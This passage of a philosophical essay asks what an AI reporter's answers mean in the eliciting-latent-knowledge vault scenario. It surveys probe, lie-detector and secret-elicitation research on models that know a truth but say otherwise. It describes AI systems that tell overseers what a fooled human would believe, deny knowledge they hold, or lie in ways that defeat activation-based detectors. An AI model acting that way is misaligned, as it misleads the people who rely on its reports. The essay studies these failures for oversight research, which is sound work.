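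The same knowledge helps with another of Byrne's cases. A man looks at a cup, says that there is a cup on the table, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. His behavior suggests that he believes the cup is there, but he could also act this way if he thought it was an illusion and wanted to hide that he had seen through the trick. To rule this out, the interpreter has to know how he would act in other circumstances. After a hidden theft, the whole system with the human simulator is in a similar position, because its predictor models the trick but the system answers as someone fooled by it would.

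If facts about internal mechanisms serve only as evidence, content still depends on dispositions, so interpretationism is unchanged. Under a training match, this evidence is very useful to the owners, who want to know which reporter they have before a thief arrives. Under a total match, the reporters have the same dispositions, so the evidence can't reveal a difference in content.

### A condition for having beliefs

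Mechanism facts could also decide whether a system has beliefs at all, and leave it to interpretation to say which ones. Byrne allows for this when he suggests telling the interpreter about a hollow shell. We could then deny that a lookup table with 1,000 rows believes anything about diamonds. The interpreter's standards still assign all the contents to the systems that pass, so interpretationism survives. (Byrne also considers a very weak version in which the interpreter decides only whether something thinks, and not what it thinks.)

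If a condition on internal mechanisms excludes only lookup tables and remote-controlled bodies, both reporters meet it, so it doesn't settle whether their contents differ. A stricter condition would count a system's answers as its own statements only if they depend on what the rest of the system takes to be true.

An example from Christiano and colleagues makes the stricter condition attractive. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". Normally we would explain this by saying that he learned it in school. But suppose someone has replaced that part of his brain with a tiny machine that computes the answer and makes his neurons produce it. Christiano and colleagues say the school explanation would then be unambiguously wrong. They are less strict about a case in which Alice asks for a random number and tiny machines lead Bob to say "7". People don't expect any explanation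 of this beyond randomness, so "he picked it at random" is acceptable.

Under the stricter condition, the system with the direct translator makes statements about the vault, but the system with the human simulator may not, because its record of where the diamond is affects its answers only through the video. The condition would therefore separate the two systems even under a total match. However, it seems too strict for people. Ben may be insincere when he ignores the mirror, but he has still said that the ferry has docked. A condition that excludes the human simulator's answers for this reason would exclude his report too.

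### Responses to interventions as data

An interpreter might also have to make sense of what happens when engineers change a system's internal states. In the intervention test, for example, engineers remove the diamond from the predictor's state but leave the video alone, and only the direct translator changes its answer.

Suppose we add 40 of these tests to the vault with the protected scale, where the reporters agree on all 1,000 ordinary inputs. The rule "it reports what the predictor's model has" fits all 1,040 of the direct translator's answers, but it has 40 exceptions for the human simulator, which take about 241 bits to list. The reverse is true of the rule "it says what a human would." By Dennett's measure of patterns, the two reporters now have different best descriptions, as they did in the original vault.

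Interpretationism survives because the interpreter still needs standards to decide what the new data show. During a test, the engineers change only the predictor's state, so the real diamond may still be safe on its pedestal. In that case, the direct translator's "No" is false and the human simulator's "Yes" is true. An interpreter who cared only about making statements true would count this in favor of the human simulator. But if she also cares whether a system's answers fit what it believes, she will favor the direct translator, because the engineers have given its system a false belief and the system reports that belief sincerely.

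But we can't require an interpretation to fit every internal fact. If it had to account for every voltage in the hardware, a physical description would always fit better than one in terms of beliefs and desires. A sensible limit is to include only the facts that an attribution implies something about, as "he learned it in school" implies something about how Bob arrived at "Paris". If we say that a system believes the diamond is there and wants to tell us the truth, we imply that it would answer differently if it came to believe the diamond was gone, but nothing about which part of the network stores the belief. So an interpreter has a reason to care about the intervention test and to ignore most other changes that engineers could make.

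Dennett and Davidson would have to give up their claim that an interpreter need not look inside the head. Under a training match, they would gain little, since the reporters' answers about hidden thefts already distinguish them. The tests matter more under a total match, but only if the predictor has suitable states.

### Following the causal route

Suppose several interpretations all fit a reporter's answers. We could give extra credit to those that match the way the answers come about. Let R(I) measure how reasonable and predictive interpretation I is, let M(I) measure how well it matches the causal route to the answers, and let w be the weight we give to that match:

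score(I) = R(I) + w × M(I).

If w is zero, facts about mechanisms don't affect the score. If w is so large that M always determines the result, R can only break ties, and little of interpretationism is left. For values in between, the standards in R can still outweigh the causal match, so the view is still a form of interpretationism.

Here is an example with invented numbers for the human simulator in the vault with the protected scale. "Its answers express its view of the diamond" gets 0.9 for R and 0.2 for M. "Its answers follow the viewer's opinion" is a less natural interpretation, so it gets only 0.7 for R, but it gets 0.8 for M. It wins if

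0.7 + 0.8w > 0.9 + 0.2w,

which means that w must be more than one third. For the direct translator, the interpretation about the diamond does better on both measures, so it wins at any weight. The two reporters therefore get different interpretations if w is above one third and the same interpretation if it is below. The standards we have considered so far don't tell us what w should be.

A high w would also lead to mistakes about people, since it would make Ben's report about Carla instead of the ferry.

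Even if the interpretation about the viewer's opinion is the best one, it could be either the flattery reading or the prefix reading, since both match the causal route. So after a hidden theft in the original vault, the causal route is evidence against the error reading but doesn't favor either of the other two. If the match is total, the causal route might lead us to attribute different goals to the two reporters even though their words mean the same thing.

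Christiano and colleagues suggest a less arbitrary way to use causal structure, though only as a rough idea for a training method. A reporter's answers are consistent with one another, so if it says that the thief has the diamond, it also says that the pedestal is empty. One hypothesis, H, would explain this consistency. It says that the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same reality, and that the reporter correctly matches the corresponding parts of their models. We look inside to find the reason for the consistency, and ask how much more likely we would be to find that reason if H were true than if the reporter were random. If the odds of H start at one to a million and the reason is ten million times as likely under H, the odds become ten to one in favor of H.

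The human simulator should do badly on this test. It searches for a human picture of events that fits the video, so its answers will be consistent whether or not that picture matches the predictor's model. Christiano and colleagues say this machinery "explains away" the consistency. They don't know how to compute the two probabilities, but an interpretationist can still use the idea. Davidson's interpreter takes coherence as support for an interpretation. That support should be much weaker when a mechanism would have produced the coherence even if the interpretation were wrong.

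### A first layer of content

Chalmers mentions a theory by Robert Williams that combines teleosemantics for perception with interpretationism for cognition. Teleosemantics holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, as in Dretske's example of bacteria. On such a theory, we can use teleosemantics to identify the evidence a subject receives through perception, and then look for the beliefs and desires that make best sense of the subject given that evidence.

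This gives the interpreter some contents before she starts. Byrne accepts that an interpreter could begin with some knowledge of a subject's beliefs without making her task trivial, but he sets such versions of interpretationism aside to examine the stronger ones. Interpretationism still holds here for the contents she has to work out, but the theory openly relies on something else for the contents in the first layer.

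Its implications for the reporters depend on how much the first layer covers. If it covers only what each reporter uses as evidence, the direct translator has the predictor's record of the diamond, while the human simulator has only the predicted video, so its "Yes" after a hidden theft could be a reasonable mistake. But a difference in evidence doesn't have to lead to a difference in content. In the vault with the protected scale, both reporters could conclude from their different evidence that the diamond is there, just as Ana and Ben both conclude that the ferry has docked.

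We might extend the first layer to the answers themselves and say that "Yes" represents what training gave it the function of tracking. That would leave nothing to interpret about the diamond question, but it wouldn't give us a clear answer, because correct labels fit both the diamond and the viewer's opinion. The function of the answers would be equally unclear for both reporters, even though they work differently.

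### What recent work asks of AI systems

Chalmers proposes a computational version of radical interpretation, which starts from the algorithm a system is running and the states it is in. For a neural network, this means its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. He thinks approaches based only on behavior have gradually fallen out of favor.

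His practical goal is "thought logging", in which one program records another's beliefs and goals as they change. On the flattery reading, a log for the system with the human simulator might show, after a hidden theft, a judgment that the diamond is gone (credence 0.99), then a goal of matching what a viewer would say, then the action of printing "Yes". On the prefix reading, the log would contain the same judgment and action but not the goal. The logging program therefore needs a theory of content to determine whether to record the goal.

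Chalmers groups many theories of content around two principles. On the information principle, a state represents what it carries information about, which depends on its causes. On the use principle, it represents what it drives further processing and behavior toward. He classes interpretationist theories under use, and says that theorists increasingly combine the two principles, because the use principle leaves many contents indeterminate and the information principle works poorly for abstract concepts. The predictor's record of the diamond satisfies both principles for the purpose of prediction. In the system with the human simulator, the record carries the same information, but the system makes almost no use of it in answering questions.

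Goldstein and Levinstein keep interpretationism closer to behavior. They say that whether a system has internal states of a certain kind is not directly relevant for an interpretationist. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. So its actions mainly need to be organized enough to explain in this way.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing mostly text doesn't rule out language models having beliefs and desires, since a person who could act only by typing could still have them. They also cite coding agents, which divide a large task into parts, write and test programs, and try something else when a plan fails. They worry more about instability, since rewording a question can change a model's answer. One response is to treat each conversation as involving a separate agent with its own beliefs and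 goals. Another is that a model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. The second response is close to the flattery reading of the human simulator.

A reporter that answered consistently would avoid the problem of instability, but we couldn't tell from its consistency which reporter it was, because a human simulator could be as consistent as the people it simulates. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that whether language models have beliefs and desires is an easier question for representationalists. Behavioral evidence is more limited for language models than for people, but researchers have complete access to the models' internals.

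Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, dispute how much that access can show. One of their examples is a set of four conditions for belief from Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024). Here is how the predictor's record of the diamond might do on each:

| Condition | What it requires of an internal state | The predictor's record |
|---|---|---|
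| Accuracy | It is true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs | Passes, since the predictor is usually right |
| Coherence | It fits with the system's other representations | Passes if it fits what the model has about the thief and the screen |
| Uniformity | It represents truth in the same way across many subjects | Unclear if the predictor knows only one vault |
| Use | It helps to produce the system's outputs | Passes for predictions, but for direct answers only with the direct translator |

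These conditions concern internal states, but "use" also depends on what the system does with those states. In both systems, the record could count as a belief because it guides predictions, but that doesn't settle whether the answers express that belief.

Friedman and Duede object that a state could meet conditions like these without being a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A defense lawyer, for example, may accept that her client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances also depend on what is at stake, so we have to see what happens when the evidence or the stakes change to tell them apart. Friedman and Duede think that current methods of reading beliefs from a network's activations are too coarse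 to show this. They propose testing behavior in many contexts and using internal tools alongside those tests.

This should work well under a training match if the contexts include hidden thefts, or at least reveal how the reporter would respond to one. Under a total match, the two reporters answer alike in every context, so behavioral tests can't separate them. That matters less to Friedman and Duede than to a philosopher who wants to know what the answers mean, because many of their questions are practical, such as when we can trust a model and whether we can predict what it will do.

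Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also begin with what models do. Goldstein and Levinstein describe them as arguing directly from language models' ability to answer questions and make suggestions to the conclusion that the models have beliefs and desires. Friedman and Duede report that Cappelen and Dever list typical features of desire and require a system to have enough of them. A system that desires something typically does what it believes will bring that thing about, takes pleasure in seeming to have it, believes that it is good, and notices information that bears on it. The human simulator acts as if it desires to agree with viewers. But if we ask it whether agreeing with viewers is good, it will tell us what a viewer would say, so its answers are poor evidence for the other features. We would have to look at its plans or its internal processing.

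### When does a model "know" that the diamond is gone?

Christiano and colleagues' informal signs of knowledge, one of which we have already met, are meant to be strong evidence when they occur together. For a hidden theft in which the system answers "Yes", the full list is roughly this:

- The question is clearly about something in the world, namely the diamond, and it was also about this in the relevant training cases.
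- "Yes" and "No" are very different answers.
- Where the diamond is has observable effects, and people roughly understand those effects.
- The AI understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly in cases that people can judge if this lowered its loss.
- The diamond's location matters to the AI's main task, since the best predictions would be different if the diamond were somewhere else.
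- Some feature of the AI's computation reliably correlates with the diamond's location, and this correlation is part of what causes the AI to achieve a lower loss.
- On this particular input, the same feature helps the AI's outputs do better than they would have done if "Yes" had been the right answer.

The causal condition on the AI's computation combines Chalmers's two principles, since it requires the feature to carry information about the diamond and the system to benefit from using that feature. It excludes a feature that correlates with the diamond but doesn't affect how well the system performs.

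The last sign is hard to apply to a perfect fake. If the video looks the same whether or not the diamond is there, the same prediction of the video is correct in both cases. The sign could be present if the system also had to predict something that depended on the theft, such as what the camera would show after a robot arm pulled down the screen. Christiano and colleagues don't require all the signs, so the absence of this one wouldn't prove that the system was ignorant.

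The signs on the list are evidence about whether the AI knows the answer to a human question whose meaning is already clear, not about what the reporter's words mean. Someone who defends the prefix reading could accept every sign, agree that the system knows the diamond is gone, and still say that its "Yes" is a true statement about what a viewer would think.

Christiano and colleagues allow that an AI might show all the signs of knowing something and still not really know it. In practice, their reliance on human judgment is close to interpretationism with facts about mechanism included in the data, since people consider behavior and computation together and decide what it makes most sense to say. If the reporters' behavior matches completely and the predictor is always right, the human simulator's "Yes" or "No" is always correct, so the system has no better answer to conceal.

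### Does the view collapse into its rivals?

Once facts about internal mechanisms count, an opponent may say that interpretationism has become representationalism or functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its typical causes and effects.

Excluding facts about internal mechanisms doesn't make interpretationism unique either. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares it with narrow dispositionalism, which identifies beliefs and desires with dispositions to behave. The two views differ in emphasis, but both hold that what counts is how an agent is disposed to act.

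The difference from representationalism is easier to defend. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that, on interpretationism, a system could have inner representations and still lack beliefs and desires because its behavior was too disorganized. An example might be a predictor with an excellent record of the diamond, connected to a planner that acted at random. Lewis's comparison with a map suggests that a system could also have a belief without a separate inner state for it.

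People who look inside a network still have to choose between interpretations of it. Christiano and colleagues ask how researchers would know which interpretation was correct when a familiar human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internal states. They expect the choice to depend on whether interpretations of different parts fit together, and on how likely it is that the concept came from the interpretation rather than from the network. An interpretationist would recognize this as interpretation that takes into account the network's internal states as well as its behavior.

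The view is harder to distinguish from functionalism, since Lewis identifies beliefs with states that play typical causal roles and also uses charity to assign their contents. But a complete causal description does not settle content by itself. We know how both reporters work, and we still can't say whether the human simulator's "Yes" after a hidden theft is flattery or a truth with a silent prefix. The "Yes" has the same causes and effects on either reading. A functionalist has to say which causes and effects belong to a belief about the diamond, and the obvious way is to pick those that would make sense for someone with that belief, which relies on the same standards of reasonableness that the interpreter uses.

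The functionalist may reply that those standards are only a shortcut, and that we could eventually describe the right causal pattern without mentioning what is reasonable. If someone produced such a description, the interpreter's standards would be unnecessary and interpretationism would no longer be distinct from functionalism. Lewis might not mind much, but this would be a bigger problem for Dennett because one of his major themes, as Byrne notes, is the failure of reductions in general.

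## What have studies of model internals shown about telling the reporters apart?

An interpretationist who takes facts about mechanism into account still has to find out what those facts are. Interpreters want to know what a reporter's answers mean given its mechanism, which is a different question from the engineers' question of which mechanism training will produce. A training method that always produced direct translators would satisfy the engineers and protect the diamond, but it wouldn't settle what a human simulator's "Yes" means.

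### Making the human simulator more expensive

Both reporters have zero training loss when the labels are correct, so Christiano and colleagues look for something to break the tie. Training would then minimize

L(r) + λ × C(r),

where C(r) is some cost of describing or running the reporter r, and λ sets how much that cost counts. They want a cost that is higher for the human simulator whatever the predictor is like. A counterexample therefore only has to be possible, not likely, and a penalty that fails their test might still work in practice.

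Their first idea is to penalize complex reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, while the direct translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. But this can fail when the predictor is very large, because the translator's rule may grow with it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the simulator takes 50 million numbers to specify and the translator takes one number for every two variables in the predictor. With 10 million variables, the translator needs only 5 million numbers, so it is simpler than the simulator. With a billion variables, it needs 500 million and is more complex. If the predictor describes a room in terms of physical fields, for example, the translator has to identify atoms, molecules and solid bodies from those fields before it can count the people in the room.

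A second penalty is on computation time. The simulator works through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking up an answer may mean combining many of them, and simulating a person may take less computation. Harder inference problems would take the simulator longer, but the training data may not contain any that help. An encrypted message, for instance, could be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues find this penalty more promising than the first, because someone might design a dataset that gives the translator a lasting advantage.

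The third penalty is on using variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, and it seems suspicious for a reporter to wait for the video when the predictor computed the theft much earlier. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will then steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, viewers are certain to think the diamond is safe, but whether it will be is still undecided. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds that *either* the diamond will be there *or* viewers will believe it is. It then answers "Yes" before an honest reporter could answer.

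Another proposal is to penalize a reporter that works with many different predictors. The translator works with only one predictor and produces gibberish with any other, while the simulator needs only the video and so works with all of them. But a simulator could check which predictor it was attached to and deliberately give nonsense answers if it was the wrong one. This check is easy if the predictor is simple to describe, as a few physical laws applied to a huge number of atoms would be. Another penalty is for answers that look inconsistent across many situations, such as reporting tampering only when it is visible. But a reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply.

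In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center received 197 further proposals in its contest, and its write-up gives counterexamples to the main families of them. Some contestants suggested recognizing the human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behavior. The Center replied that training could produce a scrambled version of the simulator that gives the same answers but is hard to adapt to another task. An interpreter who gives weight to mechanism would also face this problem, since she could have every number in the network and still fail to recognize the human model inside it. In the 2021 report, Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that a worst-case solution is possible.

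### A network that keeps track of a board

Experimenters usually start with an already trained network. Their standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output).

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The network received only lists of randomly chosen legal moves, with no description of the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had just memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its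 error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network. A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information, so they also changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. If the network uses this record of the board, its predictions should now fit the altered board. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the altered board.

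This is the intervention test from the vault, applied to a board. In half of the cases, no legal game could reach the altered position, which makes it like the state where the diamond is gone but the protected scale still shows its full weight. The network did at least as well in those cases, with 0.06 errors. So a network can respond sensibly to an internal state that never occurs on any ordinary input. One of our worries about using the test on a total match was that it might not.

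But the experiment can't distinguish truth from human opinion, because anyone who follows the moves correctly knows where the discs are. It supports attributing a world model to something like the predictor. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the work with seven kinds of language model and reports more direct evidence for a world model.

A representation may also matter more at some times than at others. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that late in a game the same network often computed the legal moves before it had represented the whole board correctly, so it may have a shortcut for nearly full boards. Yet changing its representation of the board in the second half of the game still changed its predictions in the expected way.

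### Whose concepts does a probe find?

Li and colleagues had failed to read the board with linear probes, which just take a weighted sum of the activations. When Nanda and colleagues probed for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The earlier probes had failed because the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours", not by color as people naturally describe them. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

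In Othello the mistake is fairly harmless, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, as with Fahrenheit and Celsius. Friedman and Duede raise a more serious version of the objection. A probe trained on sentences labeled "true" and "false" might instead detect whether experts widely believe a sentence, which fits almost all the same labels. Neither property can be converted into the other, and they differ in exactly the cases that matter for the vault. In the original vault of 1,000 cases, a probe that detected whether a viewer would say the diamond is there would be right about the diamond 96% of the time, which most researchers would consider an excellent score.

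*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists many such alternatives, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X". Researchers can remove some of them by choosing better sentences, but they can only use sentences they can label. Levinstein and Herrmann showed with a simple test that the danger was real. They trained probes on a 33-billion-parameter language model, using sentences about topics such as animals, cities and companies, then tested the probes on scientific facts and on similar facts with "not" added. About half the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score 50%.

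| Layer of the network | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

A probe that completely ignored the word "not" would score about 18% on the negated facts, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. The extra training in the last column included the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies, but it helped only a little, so the probes had not learned to detect truth.

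Levinstein and Herrmann add that even an accurate probe may not reveal what the model believes. If your uncle is always wrong about the stock market, you can forecast it well by reversing his predictions. But the reversed predictions are not his beliefs, because he trades on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe might extract the truth about the diamond from information that the network never uses.

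Friedman and Duede report that later research has overcome many of the problems with negation. Some of it suggests that models have two directions for truth, one that works for all statements and another that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. This finding makes probes more reliable, but adding a "not" affects "commonly believed" much as it affects "true", so a probe that handles negation correctly may still be tracking what is commonly believed.

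### Truth or Alice's opinion?

Another approach avoids human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for something in the network that behaves consistently, as beliefs should. They paired each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trained a probe to give each version a probability. If the probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the loss for that question is

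[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + [the smaller of p₁ and p₂]².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add to one. The second penalizes the probe for assigning 50% to everything. The resulting probes were often more than 80% accurate, although they were trained without labels showing which answers were true.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss can't single out truth. For any feature that each question either has or lacks, a probe can make both terms of the loss zero by setting p₁ to 1 and p₂ to 0 when the question has the feature, and the reverse when it doesn't. The feature could be that the diamond is there or that a viewer would say so, and probes for the two would get the same loss, just as the two reporters tie in training.

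The proof shows only that the wrong probes exist, not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, a model with 70 billion parameters read movie reviews, and the probes accurately distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. Then they added one of two sentences, chosen at random, to each review: "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes now predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at classifying the review itself. A probe trained on correct labels still classified the reviews well.

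In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The probes had to classify a new text before Alice had said anything about it. They differed only in their random starting values, but nearly half predicted what Alice would say about companies, while the rest predicted the correct topic. So the same network contained information about both the truth and a person's likely answer, and chance determined which one a probe found.

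Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same problem, since a language model needs to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and those beliefs will usually be consistent too. In a footnote, they say that even "Alice's opinion" is only one interpretation of what the probes found in the movie experiment. The probes might just have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end. So an interpreter who looks inside a network still has to choose between interpretations, just like one who has only its answers.

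### Models trained to be wrong when Bob is there

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) report the experiment closest to the vault. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks, which made 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the question, and to make a systematic error if the name was "Bob". On the addition task, for example, the model accepts a sum in a "Bob" question only if its first digit is one too high. Asked whether 23 + 45 is 78, it answers "False" if the name is "Alice" and "True" if the name is "Bob".

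Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's questions, where the model's answers were right, and tested them on Bob's. As they note, this training doesn't determine whether a probe tracks the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. On Bob's questions, the two differ. Probes in the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer when the model gave Bob's. Probes in later layers, closer to the output, sometimes matched the model's wrong answer instead.

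"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" tests probes on models finetuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. A probe's score is how often it ranks a true case above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. In the hardest test, probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and applied to Bob's hard ones. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained to give Alice's answers to hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between those scores. When the questions weren't restricted by difficulty, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

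This is strong evidence that a model can contain the right answer while it gives a wrong one, at least when the wrong answer follows a rule like Bob's. It doesn't show that the probes would distinguish the truth from what a well-informed person would say, because the experimenters knew the answers even to the "hard" questions, and Alice was right on all of them. To imitate hidden thefts, we would need cases in which Alice was fooled.

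It is also unclear how much the models used the correct answer on Bob's questions. Bob's rule for sums begins with the true sum, so a model may have to work out that sum to give the wrong verdict. On another task, where the model has to say whether a review is positive or negative, Bob's rule only checks whether the review contains any of 2,000 positive words, which a model could do without judging the review.

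### Truth probes since 2025

Newer studies test probes on larger models and in more unusual situations, with mixed results. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, examined 16 models and found that common methods do not reliably identify a direction for truth that carries over to new settings. In some cases, the probes did worse than asking the model directly. Models also seem to have a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false, and a probe with only two options must misclassify these statements.

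*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closest among recent results to separating truth from human opinion. In the study, a probe can distinguish falsehoods that people in some past era believed from falsehoods that nobody in that era believed. The probe's direction in the network is almost at right angles to the truth probe's direction, so at least in this case, "people then believed it" and "it is true" are different features. The study warns that truth probes may still track how coherent or likely a sentence is, rather than belief. The falsehoods it used are also ones that people today can identify, so the result doesn't show how a probe would treat a falsehood that everyone now believes.

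We also need to know whether a probe detects what is true or what the model represents as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examined models given false facts through further training or a prompt. When a prompt encouraged the models to scrutinize their beliefs, the truth probes' support fell more for false facts that came from a prompt than for those that came from training. This is encouraging for our purposes, since the predictor can be wrong and an honest reporter should report what the predictor's model contains.

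*Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment in which two language models conversed and one's assertion shifted the other's internal representation of whether a statement was true. The second model may have learned something from its partner, as people do when they trust a speaker, or the representation may partly record what the partner thinks. An experimenter could test this by making the partner obviously unreliable. The representation should then stop shifting if it reflects the second model's own belief, but keep shifting if it records the partner's opinion.

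Lie detectors face a similar problem, because someone has to establish what the model believes before calling its answer a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that many models trained to deceive didn't verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. They trained 13 new models whose written reasoning shows the contrary belief. The paper reports that detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but that every detector based on activations or output probabilities got much worse when the models had been trained to lie. This is a problem for the vault's owners, since the human simulator's false answers would also come from training.

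The human simulator is harder still to classify, because we haven't agreed that its "Yes" is a lie. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models reliably mislead people without saying anything false. On the prefix reading, the simulator does this after a hidden theft, since its "Yes" truly describes what a viewer would think. A perfect detector of falsehoods should then not flag the answer. To use such a detector to choose between the flattery and prefix readings, we would first have to decide whether to test the English sentence or the one with the silent prefix.

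### Getting a model to reveal what it won't say

Some researchers train models to keep a secret and then try to extract it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word didn't appear in the training data or the prompt, but the researchers recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations.

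Their next set of models could also deny what they knew. One adapted its replies to a female user but, when asked, said it didn't know the user's gender. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues compared ways of finding such secrets. In the techniques that did best in all settings, the investigators wrote the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue, which led it to reveal the secret. These techniques didn't involve examining the model's internals.

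We know these models use the secret information because it shapes their other replies. Only their answers to the direct question ignore it, much as the human simulator's system uses its record of the diamond for predictions but not for answers. Dennett could welcome how well purely behavioral methods did. They worked because the models weren't consistent in every possible conversation, so an interpreter who counts dispositions already had enough evidence. If two reporters matched in every possible conversation, there would be no such inconsistency to find. And since the secrets were a word or a user's gender, rather than something people are wrong about, this success doesn't show that we could recover a system's own information rather than a simulated human's opinion.

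### Reporters for real networks

The closest thing to an actual reporter is an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models on a variety of tasks and found that they could answer kinds of questions very different from those in their training. They could also describe information in the activations of fine-tuned models, although they had not been trained on activations from such models.

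However, an oracle is itself a language model, so it may be able to guess a plausible answer from the question alone, without using the activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, and cites a finding that about half of their free-text answers are too generic to check. Oracles can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from the oracle's ability to put it into words, and examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle never mentions a theft, we can't conclude that the network it describes has no record of one.

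*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the reporter inside the model, by training a second personality with access to the model's internal states. It cites evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models do. But if the trainers reward this personality only for answers they can check, they have the same problem as the vault's owners, because a personality that said what the trainers would believe could earn the same rewards as an honest one.

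We could use the intervention test to check whether an oracle, or a second personality, just tells us what a viewer would say. But we would learn about the oracle's answers, not about what the original model means by its own.
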